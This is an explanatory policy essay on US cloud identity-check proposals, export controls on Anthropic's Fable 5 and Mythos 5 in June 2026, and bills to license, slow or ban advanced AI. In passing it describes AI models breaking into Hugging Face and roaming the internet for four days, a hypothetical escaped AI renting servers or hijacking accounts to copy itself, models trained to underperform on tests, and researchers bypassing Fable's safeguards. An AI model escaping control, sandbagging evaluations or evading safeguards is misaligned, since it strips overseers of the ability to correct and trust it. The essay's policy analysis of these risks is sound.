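In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. It seems never to have finished the rule, and officials don't appear to have explained why. The proposal covered much more of the internet than its purpose required, which turned much of the industry against it. A year later President Trump revoked the executive order on which its AI provisions were based, and Washington was shifting its focus from catching hackers to denying China computing power.

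### Renting what one cannot buy

Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft sell *infrastructure as a service*, which means they rent out processing power and storage on which customers can install almost any software, including software for training an AI model. American export controls dealt mainly with the sale and shipment of chips, so a Chinese company that could not buy an H200 chip could rent the use of one in another company's data center. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called this "simply renting what they can't buy".

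A cloud provider may not know who is using its computers. A customer can often open an account with little more than an email address and a way to pay. Some customers go through resellers, which rent computing power in bulk and rent it out again, so the provider may know only the reseller.

The first attempt at a rule was aimed at foreign hackers, who were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could get the records. Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, telling the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities. According to *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department asked for comments in September 2021. President Biden's AI order of October 2023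 then gave it a second task, to learn when foreigners rented American computing power to train certain large AI models. BIS combined the two tasks in the proposal it published on 29 January 2024.

### What cloud companies would have had to do

Every American cloud provider would have needed a written *customer identification programme*. According to the full text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a provider would have to obtain a foreign customer's name, address, email, phone number and means of payment before opening an account. It would also have to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a corporate customer or exercised substantial control over it. Once the account was open, the provider would have to log the internet addresses from which the customer managed it, with dates and times, and keep the records for two years after the account was closed or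 last used.

A provider could verify identities with documents or in other ways, but it had to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who each customer was. If it could not, it needed procedures for refusing, restricting or closing the account. One stated purpose of the proposal was to make law enforcement requests easier, but it did not require companies to hand over customer files routinely. Each company would have sent the Commerce Department a yearly report on its identity checks, its foreign resellers and its tools for detecting attacks and large training runs.

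American providers would also have been responsible for making sure their foreign resellers ran the same checks. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to fix problems with its checks would have had 30 days to end the relationship. Fines could have reached $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher, and wilful violations could have led to prison.

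A provider could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks if it had a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse. In deciding, the Commerce Department would have considered whether the provider voluntarily gave investigators forensic information. This criterion would have encouraged useful cooperation but also rewarded providers for giving the government more than the law required.

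The exemption did not cover a provider's second main duty, which was to report any deal with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model with abilities that could help with cyberattacks. The duty applied when the provider had "knowledge" of such a deal. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included awareness that such a deal was highly probable, so a provider could not avoid the duty by choosing not to look.

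### A start-up that rents through a reseller

Suppose a start-up in Vietnam rents 10,000 H200s from a reseller in Singapore, which rents them from an American cloud company. Three founders each own 25% of the start-up, a Chinese company owns 24%, and an employee owns the last 1%. Before opening the account, the reseller has to identify the start-up and the three founders. It does not have to identify the Chinese company unless that company has substantial control of the start-up.

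The start-up then arranges to train a model that meets the Commerce Department's technical conditions. The reseller has 15 days to tell the American cloud company, which must tell the department within 30 days of the deal. The report covers the start-up's identity and payments, the estimated number of operations, the dates of the training run, the type of chip and how the finished weights are protected. It must also list any serious breaches of the start-up's security in the past four years. The department can ask for more information, but the start-up can keep training without its permission.

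The American company would learn all this too, even if it was developing a competing model.

The duty to report depended on a threshold that BIS had not yet set. Biden's order had set a temporary one, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. At 40% of full speed, the start-up's chips would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, and their total capacity is a tenth of what the order specified, so nobody would have had to report the start-up's training. But a foreigner who rented one cheap server to run a website would still have had to prove their identity.

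If the start-up turned out to be a front for hackers, the Commerce Department could have imposed a *special measure*, banning or restricting its accounts with every American provider. It could have done the same to all customers in a country where many people used American clouds for attacks. It would have had to publish its reasons in an unclassified document. The measure would have lapsed after 365 days unless extended, but the department could not require providers to comply during the first 180. A ban might therefore have bound providers for only about six months, and would have taken effect long after the hackers had moved elsewhere. Training a powerful model was not in itself a ground for a special measure.

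### What the industry objected to

BIS had received 522 comments by the 29 April 2024 deadline, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Some commenters asked BIS to drop the disclosure requirements, and others wanted the rule to cover fewer products and companies.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centres and cloud companies, made the most detailed case against the proposal. It pointed out that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone, including Americans. The proposal's text supports this, because it would have required providers to use reasonable diligence to establish the true identity of anyone who claimed to be American. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when it could not check its users' nationality.

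The coalition also objected that the scope was almost unlimited. The proposal covered services on which a customer could run software that was "not predefined", a phrase BIS did not explain. BIS said it meant to include proxy services, which pass on a user's internet traffic. The coalition feared that the rule would then cover virtual private networks, which people use to protect their privacy, and perhaps blogging sites. Some outside groups wanted a broad scope. The Motion Picture Association, presumably concerned about film piracy, had argued in 2022 that the rule should cover web hosting and domain name registration.

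BIS estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition responded with a survey of banks, which spent $500 to $4,500 and at least a month on each review. $39 does look low for tracing the owners of a foreign company, although banks are a poor comparison because they also have to ask where a client's money comes from. The coalition's members are mostly small and medium-sized firms, whereas the largest cloud providers could have spread the cost of lawyers and software over millions of customers. The largest providers' existing security teams would also have helped them qualify for the exemption. The rule would probably have concentrated the cloud market further, though nobody seems to have estimated by how much.

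Foreign customers could also have gone elsewhere. Akin reports a worry that honest AI developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the checks. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF agreed with the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but thought the proposals would be ineffective and could damage foreign trust in those clouds.

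The strongest objection was that identity checks might not catch many hackers. An attacker may need a server for only a few hours and can use a stolen identity, a front company or a hijacked account. In September 2023 the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee concluded that the checks were unlikely to reduce abuse and might cause friction with allies. The committee consists of industry executives, who had a stake in the outcome. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged the Commerce Department to consider the committee's findings and recommended revising or rescinding the 2021 order. When BIS announced the proposal, it had pointed out that other industries already used such checks to guard against risks such as fraud, theft and support for terrorism. But the coalition complained that three years after the order, the government still had no reliable data on which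 cloud services attackers used or how much harm the checks would prevent.

A different complaint about the AI provisions was that providers could not tell when they had to report. A cloud company normally doesn't look at what runs on its computers, yet it would have had to judge whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks. The coalition asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own statements. That would have been easy for providers, but the customers with the most to hide would have been the most likely to lie. The coalition also objected that BIS planned to set the technical threshold without first asking for comments.

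### The case for checking only the largest customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had already proposed a narrower scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). It would apply only to customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model, and the government would adjust the threshold as the technology changed. They argued that rented computing power is easier to control than chips, because a provider can limit a customer's use or cut off access at any time, while a chip is hard to take back once sold.

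*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan and others, addresses the worry that providers would have to spy on their customers. A provider already knows what hardware a customer is using, for how long and how heavily. It can use this information to estimate the total number of operations, and often to tell whether the customer is training a large model or running a finished one, without reading the customer's data. The paper proposes that providers keep such records, verify what large customers tell them and cut off those who break the law.

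This answers most of the objections for large training runs. At $2 per chip per hour, the Vietnamese start-up would pay about $140 million for its 290 days. Nobody pays a bill that large with a stolen credit card, and even a $4,500 identity check would add almost nothing to it. Very few customers train models at this scale, so the great majority of cloud users would keep their privacy. SB 1047's clause on computing clusters used the same approach, though it also covered American customers.

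But a narrow scheme would do little about the hackers the 2021 order was meant to stop. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, and the attackers that Britain's cybersecurity agency described in November 2026 were using cheap models they had downloaded. To catch them, a government would have to check small customers, where the costs and loss of privacy are greatest. BIS put both schemes into one rule, so the better-supported duty to report large training runs was tied to much broader requirements that the industry was fighting.

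### Neither finished nor withdrawn

The proposed rule is probably still officially pending. Akin expected BIS to issue a final rule, but the Federal Register entry records only a proposal, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as unfinished in March 2025. BIS does not seem to have completed or formally withdrawn it since.

Trump weakened the rule in January 2025 when he revoked Biden's AI order, which was the main legal basis for the duty to report AI training. The identity checks rested on Trump's own 2021 order, so his administration could still have finished that part.

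A bill from June 2026 also suggests that no reporting duty is in force. Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act to let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse, IANS reports. Companies would have little need for this permission if a rule already required them to report. Gottheimer said the bill would give them legal clarity.

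### From catching hackers to excluding Chinese companies

The 2024 proposal was poorly suited to keeping computing power from China. It would have revealed who was renting, but a Chinese company that gave its real name could usually have kept renting. It also applied only to American providers, so a Malaysian company with a data centre full of Nvidia chips could have rented them to customers without checking who they were.

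Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, took a more direct approach in April 2025 when he introduced the Remote Access Security Act. He argued that controls on physical exports let China reach American technology through the cloud, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most of BIS's chip rules. That law does not explicitly address remote access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The bill would define remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection, and Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) reports that BIS could then require a licence for it.

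This power would be broader than the 2024 proposal because BIS could refuse customers access altogether instead of just learning their names. It could refuse even a customer who wanted to train a harmless translation model. But the power would be narrower in another way, because an American criminal could rent the same chips without a licence. The bill would also give the US government more control over other countries' AI developers, because a company that depended on rented American chips could lose its licence halfway through training a model.

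A House committee approved the bill by 51 votes to 0 two days after its introduction, according to FastDemocracy's *Remote Access Security Act*. The full House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill was easy to support partly because it grants a power and leaves the costly details to BIS. Working out those details would revive much of the 2024 argument, since a cloud company can't refuse Chinese customers without finding out which customers are Chinese.

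The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which had already received a companion bill from two Republicans and two Democrats. In mid-November the Associated Press reported only that the House bill had passed that chamber. It will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

BIS has meanwhile brought identity checks back as a condition of supplying chips. Its January 2026 rule on the H200 (Federal Register, 2026) requires Chinese buyers to screen for unauthorised remote users, and its November rule requires foreign data centres to find out whether their customers are Chinese. Both rules work by controlling exports, and nothing leaves the country when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, so they apparently do not cover such rentals. The Remote Access Security Act could cover them.

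### What a customer's name reveals about a model

Misalignment appeared in the 2024 proposal only in a definition. The text used Biden's description of dangerous models, which included those that could evade human control through deception. But the reports would have covered how many operations a training run used and how the developer protected the weights, not whether anyone had tested the model's behaviour. The proposal also exempted American customers and did not apply to developers that trained models on their own chips. The government would have learned nothing from it about the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

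Identity checks could help indirectly, because a government that wanted to inspect or stop a dangerous training run would first need to know where it was taking place and who was responsible. Checks might also hinder an AI system that had escaped its developer and was trying to rent computers to run copies of itself. Such a system could pay for a server more easily than it could prove that it was a particular person, but if it was good at hacking, it could use a real customer's account instead.

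## Who may stop the release of a dangerous model?

No American law clearly lets the government stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead used export controls to bar foreigners from using two Anthropic models, three days after their release. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut the models off for everyone. Otherwise, companies mostly decide for themselves, and they have offered some of their strongest models only to partners they chose.

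Officials issued the June order to prevent misuse, and most critics objected that it gave those officials too much power. Misalignment hardly came up until July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Misalignment has since become a main reason for proposals to slow or ban development of stronger models.

### Eighteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking ability, to selected partners under Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company at first considered the model too dangerous to release.

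On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models to cover, based on classified tests of hacking ability. Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other partners received it, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order ruled out using this framework to create a mandatory licence. It also left out misalignment, since a model that deceived its developer but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

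A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had filters to block dangerous hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to approved organisations. Anthropic had spent the previous weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived on the afternoon of Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order applied to a user in Paris and to a French engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's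 offices. The company had no reliable way to check nationality and disabled both models worldwide that evening.

Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, cites a Reuters report that Lutnick warned in his letter that Chinese or Russian military intelligence could use the models. But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics. The company learned that officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

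The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, called it grave and claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic answered that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other companies' public models could also find.

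Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that they could do the same things. These tests are the best public evidence on the point, but Anthropic ran them itself and had a great deal of money at stake. The government published nothing to contradict them. The government may also have had another reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it.

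On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He lifted the order entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. AI researchers use that word in a different sense.

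The underlying model had apparently not changed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. If Anthropic was right that the weakness was minor, the government gained much more from these promises than from the filter, but if the weakness was as dangerous as the government believed, the order led to a fix in under three weeks.

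There was no agreed way to decide between these views. Anthropic has since proposed scoring such weaknesses on four points: how much they add to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how much skill they require and how easily others could discover them. With a scale like this, officials could have told Anthropic in advance what would lead them to act.

### Is using a model an export?

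Lutnick used an *"is informed" letter*, which lets BIS require a single company to get an export licence, effective immediately. BIS doesn't have to publish the letter or ask for comments first. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. This rule fits the government's stated fear but doesn't explain why the order also covered Canadians and Japanese.

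Both grounds require an export. Sending a model's weights abroad would probably qualify. Showing them to a foreigner in the United States probably would too, because the rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export to that person's home country. But people who use a closed model receive only its answers.

BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they did not receive the underlying technology. The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau power over remote use, which also suggests that it lacked that power, though Congress sometimes passes a law just to confirm a power that was in doubt.

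The government has two possible replies. The first, suggested by Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is that a model's answers might count as controlled technology, since the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include hacking tools. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted the models rather than particular answers. Most of Fable's answers would have nothing to do with hacking, so this theory could justify a ban on all use only if the filters were unreliable, which was in dispute.

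The other reply is that a foreign developer could distil the model, so giving access might amount to handing over the technology. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software, whose source code a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct from the version that runs on a computer. The rules still don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Distillation is a more practical threat than this comparison implies, and the White House later accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. But copying a model this way takes a very large number of answers, so limits on suspicious heavy users would address the danger without cutting off a student in Brazil.

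Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the government's legal position was at least plausible. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter, called the position "novel and uncertain". A legal software company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but the government lifted it a week later. No court seems to have decided the question, so BIS could make the same claim again.

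### A secret letter to one company

Hoefer distinguishes two ways a government might decide which models to restrict. It can judge a model by its marginal risk, as Anthropic did in its own defence, or it can act on any dangerous ability, even if other models share it. Hoefer takes the second approach seriously because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The second approach is also easier to apply, because officials need not know what every other model can do.

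But that argument for haste is much stronger for open models than for Fable, because Anthropic kept Fable's weights and could cut off all its users within hours, as it did. The order thus applied to the kind of model whose release is easiest to reverse. If Anthropic had published the weights, it might have escaped the order, since the export rules exempt published software.

The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised that customers anywhere could run it on their own machines. The Japanese developer Sakana promoted a model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, see these announcements as responses to the order. Z.ai must have trained its model well before 12 June, so the order can have affected only the timing and marketing of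 the release. But the order gave foreign customers a good reason to prefer models that the US government cannot switch off. Anyone can remove the safeguards from those models, so the order, which was meant to limit misuse, may have made misuse harder to control.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that such a ban denies most engineers at American AI companies access to their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading developers are foreign-born. That overstates the problem, since many of those people are citizens or permanent residents. The order could still have stopped some of the researchers best able to repair Fable's safeguards from working on the model. Lutnick did not exempt Anthropic's foreign employees until 26 June, and the exemption covered only Mythos 5.

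The way officials made the decision worried people who fear concentrated power. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through the review by other departments that normally comes before an export licence decision, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said no such review was required. He also said that the government had assessed the risk itself, but that another part of the Commerce Department had done that work.

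The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, the company it had singled out. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and in February the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that this dispute led some people to suspect the order was aimed at Anthropic rather than at a danger. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by celebrating the order. But the administration lifted it within three weeks and also asked Anthropic's main rival to limit a release, which doesn't look like simple retaliation. Outsiders could not tell whether the order was a safety measure or a punishment because the evidence was secret.

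### Licensing in practice

On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It had planned a general release but held back at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this to become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration allowed a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

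The Center, a liberal think tank, argues that a request is not voluntary when the last company to resist one lost its two best models. Kessler's testimony supports this. Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reprints a CNBC story in which a White House official denied that the government approves releases. But CNBC's sources said that officials had begun deciding which companies could use new models.

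This arrangement lacks some of the protections of an ordinary licence. A drug company can read the rules, submit evidence and appeal if the regulator refuses, whereas AI developers had no published standard to meet. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. The Center imagines officials giving one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but such favouritism would be hard to detect in a secret process. The Center still wants the government to have a temporary power to restrict models, provided that Congress requires disclosure and courts can review each decision.

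The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but would not reveal the contents or who had seen them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text, the list of trusted partners and any records of the government's legal authority, and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

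Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records, totalling 60 pages, including the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. For the framework, the government claimed exemptions that protect classified material, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal discussions.

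Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed test of hacking ability could help hackers, and a developer could train a model to do badly on it. But these risks don't explain why the public cannot know which officials make the decisions or how a company can challenge them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, points out that it is unclear even which models the framework covers, and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models, which would weaken one of the few independent checks on them.

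### When the company decides

Anthropic had made the same kind of choice in April, when it picked the first partners for Project Glasswing. By June, Mythos had reached several hundred organisations that run important infrastructure around the world, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. OpenAI had a similar programme, Daybreak.

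Restricted access probably reduced misuse, but it gave a private company power over other people's security. Banks in the programme could find and repair flaws months before banks outside it, which had no right to appeal their exclusion. Anthropic also gained grateful customers and closer ties to governments. Its power was narrower than the government's, since it could not stop OpenAI from offering a competing model to the excluded banks. When officials took over some of these choices in the summer, power moved from companies to the executive branch, but the public gained no new way to check the power of either.

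A company can go further and keep a model entirely to itself. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published on 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far stronger than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

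Restricting a model to internal use keeps it away from criminals, but does much less to protect against misalignment. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a power to block releases would not have prevented the break-in. Internal use is also the worst option for concentration of power. The company could use the world's best AI for research, hacking or political strategy while everyone else had only weaker models, and outsiders might not know how large the difference was.

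After the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the bill as a response to the rogue model. Unlike the June order, the bill puts misalignment first. It would also establish a shutdown power in public law, but that power would work only if someone noticed the problem in time. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days.

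### Proposals to slow development

Days before Lutnick's letter, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a legal power to block the release of frontier models that outside testers found unacceptably risky, along with protection against political favouritism. In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies and a government power to block risky training as well as releases. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

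The waiting period is mainly a safeguard against misalignment. A new model with a hidden fault might pass it on to the model it helped to build, and a delay would give researchers time to find the fault. Filters on what the public can ask would not prevent this, because the danger does not involve criminals. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan would also place a great deal of trust in whichever officials could block training, and the June order showed how the same administration had used a much less explicit power.

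Sacks, who had defended the June order, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, usually to keep out competitors. His objection puts concentration of power first, specifically the power of the companies. Anthropic could afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a startup, and a rule it helped write might suit its own methods.

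Sacks's objection is less convincing against the waiting period, because the developer with the strongest model would lose the most time while a follower could keep working and catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. Critics can read that as evidence that the leaders would all benefit, but rivals who each fear losing a race also have an honest reason to want a rule that binds them all. A threshold that covered only the few most capable models would do little to keep out newcomers, but a lower one would make the objection much stronger.

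Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop development rather than slow it. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill also treats misalignment as the main danger, because it bans such systems regardless of their owner or purpose, whereas a licence or a test would make sense only if someone could control a system that passed.

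*Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Whether it would depends on how broadly regulators and courts read the list of precursors, but a broad list is hard to avoid if the aim is to stop development before it reaches the dangerous system. The bill would keep any American company from controlling superintelligence, but it would also give the new department great power over the industry. The ban would not bind China, so it could slow the most advanced work only in the United States unless other countries agreed to do the same. Sanders has addressed companies' power more directly in another bill, which Graylin and Rosenwasser describe as giving the public a 50% stake in the leading developers.

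In November Casar named a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This measure was narrower, and it addressed a concern similar to Amodei's, though Amodei would delay such work rather than prohibit it. Either approach would need a legal distinction between AI that helps programmers with routine work and AI that designs its successor, and developers already use AI for much of the work between those two extremes. By early December Congress had passed neither the ban nor a law like the one Amodei wanted, and the Commerce Department could still send another letter.
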